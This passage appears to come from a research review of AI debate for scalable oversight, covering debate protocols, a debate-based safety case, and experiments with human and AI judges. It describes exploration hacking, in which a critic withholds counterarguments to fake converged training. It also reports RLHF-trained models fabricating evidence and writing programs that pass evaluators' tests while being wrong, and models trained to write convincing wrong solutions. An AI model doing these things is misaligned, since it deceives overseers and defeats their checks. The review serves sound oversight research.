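The protocol therefore works only for arguments that meet a stability condition. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the answer to the main claim then has at most a probability *ρ* times *ε* of being wrong, however the errors are distributed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies show a drug to be effective, when two thirds of them do. That majority is lost only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a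 4% chance. For a chain of 1,024 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 1,024. If exactly one step is always wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only about a 0.1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certainly wrong.

Each round counts *ρ* times as much as the one before. If Bob starts with a false probability, he must either contradict himself later or stay wrong until the judge decides the last subclaim. Because the weights grow, Alice's gain when either happens outweighs her earlier losses.

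Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees for a debate with *d* levels of splitting. If Alice knows a stable way to split the question and can answer every subclaim, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she is sometimes dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about the share of her answers that are right, times 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, while an Alice who is right 70% of the time earns at most about 0.7/256. The second guarantee does not require stability, so Alice cannot gain from an unstable false argument. Because the first guarantee does require it, she may also fail to win with an unstable true argument.

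An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not how to find it in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the strategy by repeatedly comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. The limit on Bob's computation also grows eightfold with each additional subclaim per split, which alone contributes a factor of about a billion when there are ten subclaims. The guarantee is only an average over many questions, so a dishonest Alice may still do well on some of them. Because Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

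Many correct arguments are unstable too. A proof usually fails if a single step is wrong, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

### A simpler protocol, and a limit on what any protocol can do

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that works for the same stable arguments but gives Bob a much simpler job. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to debate further. He uses the structure of the argument to calculate the chance of picking each subclaim, so he doesn't need to know which are false.

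One of their examples is a claim that most papers in a field support a statistical assumption. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support it but most do not, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be false examples, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a false one at random. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to error.

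With *d* levels, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/*ρ^d*. For *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so about 293 debates are enough to catch a false answer with 99% probability. By comparison, three levels with 99 subclaims per claim would produce 970,299 claims to check. This protocol guarantees a minimum chance of catching each false answer, whereas prover-estimator debate gives a guarantee only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

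In these repeated debates, a single loss counts against Alice, so the judge must be right about the last subclaim every time. If a judge wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 debates about 95% of the time. A rule that tolerated some losses would need more debates.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions. If Alice splits a chain of 1,024 steps in half ten times, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time must ask about at least 819 of the steps, even with an honest Bob's help. In this proof, Bob has no special insight into which steps are wrong. A critic that recognised likely errors could do better, but nobody can guarantee that a critic will recognise a deliberately hidden error.

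### When both debaters know the same things

A critic who knows something that the proposer doesn't might find an error that the proposer could not. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) derived a formula for how much debate gains from such a difference in knowledge, compared with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a single model trains on scores that an AI gives its outputs according to written principles.

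Young represents each model's knowledge as the set of directions in which the model can produce outputs. An output's score depends on how far it points in a preferred direction. Let *K* be the best score that the better of the two models can reach alone, and let *η* measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. The advantage of debate is then √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*.

If the models know the same things, *η* is zero and debate adds nothing. Small differences also add little. With *K* = 0.8, an *η* of 0.1 improves the score by 0.006, while an *η* of 0.6 improves it by 0.2. A later section on weaker AI models as judges covers how much real models' errors overlap.

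The formula assumes a single model already finds the best output its knowledge allows and the score is always correct. In practice, a judge may reward a bad output by mistake, and a critic can help correct the mistake even if it knows nothing the proposer doesn't. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training through self-play prevented the collapse in accuracy they saw when they trained on AI feedback without an opponent.

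Young also showed that competition can prevent debaters from combining what they know. In Young's example, the best answer needs knowledge from both debaters and scores 1.0, while the best answer they can reach without coordinating scores 0.7. Once the incentive to win exceeds the 0.3 difference, the debaters no longer reach the best answer.

### What a safety case based on debate would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute worked out what such an argument would need if a developer trained a system with debate. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research for its developer in an offline data centre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research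 paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. With those strategies, the system's answers are wrong in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. The error rate stays that low during use, because the developer keeps training the system through debate.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

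For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible, as if the system were choosing its errors to cause damage. The argument can therefore work only in settings where serious harm would require many bad actions.

The second claim depends on the critic. A debate follows only one path through a tree of arguments, but its result should match what judges would conclude if they could examine the whole tree. With an obfuscated argument, the two can differ, because examining the whole tree would reveal an error that the critic cannot locate. UK AISI based its sketch on prover-estimator debate, so its argument also requires stability, but the sketch offers no evidence of stability. The institute hoped that later protocols might relax this condition. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound that limits that hope, although a developer might still be able to turn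 an unstable argument into a stable one.

The first claim depends on exploration in training. A model might deliberately avoid trying some strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. A critic could withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Training would then appear to have finished even though a better critic was possible. One proposed check is to keep training the critic while the proposer stays fixed. If the proposer's reward barely falls, UK AISI would treat that as evidence against it. The institute did not know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably and called this a major gap.

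The second claim also depends on good human input, because examining the whole tree would not help if judges got its final claims wrong. In the sketch, an AI model imitates human judges during training, so the developer must show that people make few systematic errors and that the model imitates them accurately. Trial debates in mathematics could provide some evidence, but people may make different errors on questions without a checkable answer.

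UK AISI expects random errors by judges to cancel out over the course of training and worries mainly about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues found that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes, but this does not contradict UK AISI's expectation because their result concerns errors in the worst possible places. To limit systematic errors, Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. They expected that showing human input to be good would be one of the hardest parts of the case, and judged that the techniques available in 2025 did not yet make the whole argument strong.

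## Experiments with judges who cannot read the source

UK AISI's sketch depends on people judging the last claims of a debate well. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published four experiments on how well people judge whole debates about short stories. The first two found no benefit from debate, and the next two found a clear one. The AI debaters were GPT-4 and other models from 2023 or earlier, which are far weaker than today's, so the AI results are now mainly of historical interest. The designs still matter because later researchers copy or react to them.

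### The reading task

All four experiments took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a multiple-choice reading test. Writers read texts of 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly old science-fiction stories, and wrote questions about them. Five people then tried to answer each question after skimming or searching the text for 40 seconds, and three or five others after reading it in full. Most of the hurried readers chose a wrong answer on about half of the 6,737 questions, which form the hard subset. When three new readers answered a sample of the hard questions with the full text, their majority answer was right 89.1% of the time.

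Researchers turn a question into a debate by keeping the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. They give the debaters the story but withhold some or all of it from the judge. The story represents what an advanced AI might know that its supervisor lacks the time or means to learn. Because the stories are obscure fiction, judges can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that this substitute is limited because hiding a text doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas a future AI may also reason or persuade better than its judge.

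### Two experiments that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus for every judge they convinced.

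The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They could search the whole story, so the text was only partly hidden. They also saw excerpts and arguments on some questions, only excerpts on others, and neither on the rest. The excerpts helped, but the arguments did not. In the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. Nearly a quarter of the 91 workers who answered a survey said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

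The writers had argued independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in anyone else's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The wrong answer was that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters, and the counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

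This time, the researchers selected 16 judges for accuracy from a pool of 32. The judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could again consult the story. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time and abstained on the rest. With excerpts alone, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage abstaining, judges were wrong about 13% of the time in both conditions.

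Bad writing probably does not explain this result. Parrish and colleagues gave a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments an average rating of more than 7 out of 10, and found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the other side.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let judges read only the passages of the story that debaters chose to quote, which the software highlighted as genuine. The 19 participants both debated and judged, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. They had twice as much space as a debater, so judges saw about as much text per round as in a debate.

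Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds versus 4.0. The evidence is fairly modest, partly because the team began collecting consultancies months after the first debates, and the group of participants had changed by then. Debate's advantage in accuracy was still significant, but only just, after allowing for differences between judges (*p* = 0.049).

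The team also scored judges on their confidence, using the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the exchange. A judge who answered 50–50 at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so they would have scored better on average by answering 50–50 than by hearing from the consultant.

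When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. When defending the wrong answer, human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Michael and colleagues concluded that debate might become useful once AI systems could argue and deceive as well as people.

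### AI debaters selected for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained the missing result with AI debaters a few months later. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, each writing up to 150 words per round. A program marked the quotations that matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only those.

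The team made debaters more persuasive without using the answer key. In the strongest version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second copy that had not seen the story picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. The consultants' arguments went through the same selection.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

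In the main human test, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The AI judge was right 48% of the time without help, which is close to chance and suggests that it had not memorised the stories in training. When it could read the story, it was right 92.5% of the time.

More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, because selecting among drafts helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancy, selection helped the wrong side more and the judge became less accurate. In a smaller test with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, human judges were also less accurate with weaker debaters. Selection puts much less pressure on a model than training it to win, which a later section covers.

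Confident verdicts were fairly reliable. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them.

Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small replication, used the same code and GPT-4 Turbo without selecting for persuasiveness. On 40 questions, an AI judge was right 82.5% of the time after a debate and 40% of the time without help. Debate can therefore help on this task without especially persuasive debaters, although 40 questions are too few to say by how much.

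### What changed between the experiments

In all four experiments, the debaters could read the whole story. The other conditions differed:

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Human debaters (2023) | AI debaters (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge could read | Whole story, for 90 seconds | Whole story, for 5 minutes | Quotations only, no time limit | Quotations only |
| Turns per debater | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average | 3 |
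| Replies to the other side | None | One | Until the judge stopped | In rounds 2 and 3 |
| Space for argument | 500 characters | 500 characters for the first argument | 750 characters per turn | 150 words per turn |
| Space for quotation | 1–3 excerpts of 250 characters | 1–3 excerpts with the first argument, more optional | 250 of the 750 characters | Within the 150 words |
| Judge's questions | No | No | Yes | In some debates |
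| Comparison | Excerpts without arguments | Excerpts without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy, or no help |

Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for finding a benefit when Parrish's team had not. Their judges could not skim the story and so had to rely on the debaters. Their debaters always had to expect another reply, which made lying riskier. Their judges could also ask about whatever was unclear.

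Later evidence makes the last explanation less likely, at least with AI debaters. Khan's team found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and AI judges did slightly worse when they could. AI judges were also most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 became clearly less accurate after the second. Human judges may benefit more from a long exchange. In the 2023 experiment, a quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates came from judges who had stopped after a single round.

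More time alone probably would not have changed Parrish's results. In pilot tests of the one-turn design, accuracy was nearly the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the five-minute limit in the second experiment produced no benefit.

That leaves access to the story and the debaters' skill as likely causes, but no experiment isolated either. To isolate the effect of access, researchers would have to show the same debates to two groups of judges, one with the story and one without. Comparing accuracy across the existing experiments cannot settle the matter, because the questions and judges differed and only the two-turn judges could abstain.

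The later teams also changed the comparison, testing whether hearing two sides is better than hearing one or none. Parrish's team had tested whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts chosen by both sides. Both findings can be true, because evidence from both sides may help a judge a great deal even if the arguments around it add nothing.

### Finding evidence or exposing bad reasoning

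The main objection to the positive results is that some of debate's advantage may come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Elasky and colleagues infer this because the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. Their support is indirect, because Parrish's experiments differed in several other ways and Khan's tests without a hidden text used other datasets. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, adds a reason to suspect retrieval, reporting that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions. Michael's team had tried to limit this problem by leaving out questions that needed only a sentence or two of context.

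In the most direct test, which Khan's team ran, GPT-4-Turbo judged debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues explain that free text makes it easier for the dishonest side to mislead. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read. Human judges seem to have relied on quotations too. In a survey during the study, 13 of 16 said they mostly used the quotations to decide.

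Even so, an opponent can quote the damaging passages that a consultant will leave out. In Michael's experiment, 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In Khan's, the figure was 74%. Judges could ask for contrary evidence, but if none appeared, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it did not exist.

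A judge can also hear both sides' evidence from two speakers who don't respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which a later section covers, compared this setup with debate and with a single consultant. On easy questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two opposing consultants and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing the second side therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on easy questions and about 60% of it on hard ones. Any benefit from the debaters' replies to each other would have to come from the remainder.

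Michael and colleagues partly answer the objection. Their debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average and their consultants 5.8%, yet the judges of debates were more accurate. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who knows the story fails to refute it, so the judge needs less direct evidence. If so, the critic does more than retrieve evidence. But the same figures would result if opponents picked more revealing quotations, and the experiment had no quotations-only condition to separate the two explanations.

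*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues instead that hiding the story makes the outcome more sensitive to reasoning skill, because the judge has to decide on the quality of the arguments. Khan's quotations-only result counts against this, at least when GPT-4-Turbo is the judge.

Retrieval is still useful, since a supervisor who cannot read a million lines of code would benefit from a critic that finds the ten lines that matter. But these experiments are weak evidence that a critic can help a judge who has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024) found that judges did better with debate than alone on reading tasks where the text was hidden from them, but results on other tasks were mixed (see the section on visible answers).

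### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Making consultants defend the wrong answer half the time weakens the baseline most when the judge is trusting. Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that Khan's AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that always does so scores exactly 50%, so the AI judge's 54% with consultants is better evidence of its gullibility than of the value of an opponent.

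Fleming's replication shows how much debate's lead over consultancy depends on making the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. The AI judge was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 32.5% of the time when it defended the wrong one, an average of 65%. (Fleming's table gives 57.5%, which does not match the two results.) GPT-4 Turbo was right 85% of the time when it read the story and answered by itself. If a consultant chose its own answer with that accuracy and the judge trusted it to the same degree, the judge would be right about 88% of the time, compared with 82.5% for debate. The estimate is rough, since such a consultant would mostly err on harder questions, but it shows that debate's lead on this task could vanish with a consultant that usually defends the right answer.

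Michael and colleagues chose the even split so that consultancy would represent a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. On this view, the experiments measure protection against an adviser that may be deceptive. The split also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. Kenton, Goodman and Shah also tested AIs that chose their own side and found that the wrong answer convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

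The comparison with unaided judges avoids the problem of the consultant. In Khan's study, debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over this baseline for both human and AI judges. This is a weak test, however, because almost any honest information about a story will help a judge who knows nothing about it.

### How much rests on one dataset

The positive results come from one kind of task, a caveat Michael gave in his talk. Fleming's replication used the same questions and code, so it does not address this caveat. The researchers also filtered the questions heavily. Khan's team kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous, whereas Parrish's team found that both answers were defensible for some questions about mood or interpretation. Debate may work less well on such questions, and many of the decisions people would want help with are like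 them.

Khan's team chose QuALITY partly because its long stories give both sides something to quote. They had first tried other benchmarks without a hidden text, with little success, and reported those failures in an appendix. On many of those questions, a model assigned the wrong answer could not build a plausible case and often conceded, which would have inflated the judge's accuracy.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect debates in other fields to need their own checkable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also point out that a model may have learned things in training that no source it can quote would confirm.

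## Human judges with prior beliefs and little time

The judges in the last section could not read the whole story, or had little time to read it. In practice, people who check an AI's answer may have all the material but only a few minutes to review it, and they may already have an opinion. Two experiments from 2024 measured how well people with little time judge an AI's work without a critic. Later experiments added an opponent or other help, and examined people's prior beliefs about the topic or the AI.

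### Checking alone and in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings, makes the model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The 35 people who evaluated the answers had three minutes for each and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it on their own inputs.

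After training, the evaluators approved more of the outputs, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators also accepted many more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | False acceptance, before → after training | Wrong verdicts, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
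| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to contradict itself less. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test its evaluator tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the change.

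The reward partly explains the result for programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A model trained this way will naturally fool people who write simple tests. Wen and colleagues defend the choice by showing that this reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). When they rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often.

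Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to get the right final answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to write longer solutions and solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

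Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model, the verifier, to the training. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The large model learned to convince the verifier. In its helpful role it earned a reward for convincing solutions that were right, and in its sneaky role for convincing solutions that were wrong.

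By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the model's solutions before any training, and many more of the solutions were right. The helpful solutions were still right less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method needs an answer key, which is missing for the problems where oversight matters most. It also produces a model that is good at writing wrong solutions that look right. In a pilot test whose design the team considered flawed, contractors got worse at judging these sneaky solutions from one round to the next.

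The experiments show that a wrong answer can become more convincing without anyone intending it, which is a reason to want an opponent who points out the flaw. The models in both experiments are long outdated, so we can't tell from the figures how often today's models mislead people in a hurry.

### Controversial claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an opposing debater helps people judge claims on a topic they already have views on. From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 judges who held mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. This is true, but someone who believes in masks might be inclined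 to reject it.

GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources. The consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could ask questions, and took about 11 minutes. Judges gave a verdict before and after. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

| Judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after consultancy |
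|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 among sceptical ones, where it was not statistically significant. However, debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept their answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. The difference between the two leads may be due to chance, since a test of whether the effect of debate depended on prior views gave *p* = 0.13.

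The experiment is also a weaker test of bias than it looks from its design, because the two groups were almost equally accurate before the sessions. Being sceptical about COVID-19 evidently had little effect on how people judged these claims.

In the version of the paper with these figures, only AI judges assessed claims about climate change. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people assessed them too, and debate's lead over consultancy was 4–10% across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 claims was about 10 points, so the lead on climate claims was presumably smaller.

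### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false one. They then ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. Each judge first said which of two general statements about a topic was true, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The judge then chose between two specific claims. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

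Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific claims over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. They had to argue consistently with the matching general statement, so in this debate one side cited Concorde while the other said reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist. The judge then chose again.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Consultancy nevertheless raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

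The size of the gain depends on the mix of prior beliefs among the judges. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, so they randomly removed surplus responses from unbalanced groups. Judges who began with the true general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2% on the specific claims, and those who began with the false one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. If 80% of judges had held the true belief, the same results would have raised the overall score from about 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. Because each group was small, neither group's improvement was statistically significant by itself.

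An accuracy of 57.6% is also low for a choice between two answers. With 92 judges, the margin of error runs from about 47% to 67%, so judges may have been no better than a coin toss after the debate. The evidence that they improved is stronger than the evidence that they became accurate, since part of the improvement only brought them up to 50% from a lower starting point.

Confident verdicts were somewhat more reliable. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate and discussion experiments and kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. In the hidden-source experiment by Khan's team, accuracy at the same threshold was 94%.

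Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answer a question about another claim on the same topic. Judges of the supersonic debate, for example, might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, but the second figure was not significantly above chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). They infer transfer because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is consistent with both full transfer and none.

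### Several judges instead of one

Human judges were most accurate when their verdicts were combined. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and calculated what each panel would have decided. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (*p* = 0.028 for both).

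These panels existed only in the analysis, and their members never voted as a group. Much of their advantage over single judges comes simply from taking a majority. If three independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right about 61% of the time. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. With votes weighted by confidence, panels were right after the debate 86.1% of the time when most members began with the true general belief, and 44.4% of the time when most began with the false one. The theoretical case for juries, which a later section covers, depends on judges making different mistakes.

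In another experiment, discussing a debate did not make people more accurate. They read the debate and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people deliberated with two AI models instead, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Both changes in accuracy could be due to chance.

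### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI models that were less capable than the debaters. Without any instructions about what to believe, the models performed as follows:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
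| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | under 0.01 |

The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, but GPT-5.2 did. Claude Sonnet 4's fall in accuracy after debate is not significant at the 5% level, but its fall after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, is (*p* = 0.041). Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little.

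The three smallest models had a simpler problem. They favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true claim came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Their losses therefore reflect the order of the arguments more than the content.

The researchers imitated people with false beliefs by instructing the larger models to hold such beliefs. After debate, the accuracy of models given a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. These results are hard to compare with the rise from 20.0% to 44.4% among people, because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction. In the COVID-19 experiment,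 GPT-4o judges given the profiles and beliefs of real participants were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile.

Panels of AI judges were sometimes less accurate after discussion. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority, so discussion mostly moved judges toward the majority view. But for panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic profiles, so the experiment cannot show whether the mix of models or the profiles made the difference.

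### Trusting a system that is usually right

A judge can also have prior beliefs about the AI itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told 106 freelancers that GPT-4's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Over several weeks, each person received 48 questions with two possible answers. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, people estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

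Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not help, as those who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts reviewed the questions for the problems that GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their own research, even when the answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that they couldn't settle the question because the legal material was too hard, and that "more often than not, AI is correct".

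Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. But some of the rise could be reasonable. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes a fifth of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should then raise their confidence from 75% to about 79%. Most wrong answers would survive the research, so confidence in them would rise even without bias. People are biased only if their confidence rises by more than their research justifies, and the experiment does not measure how likely the research was to expose an error.

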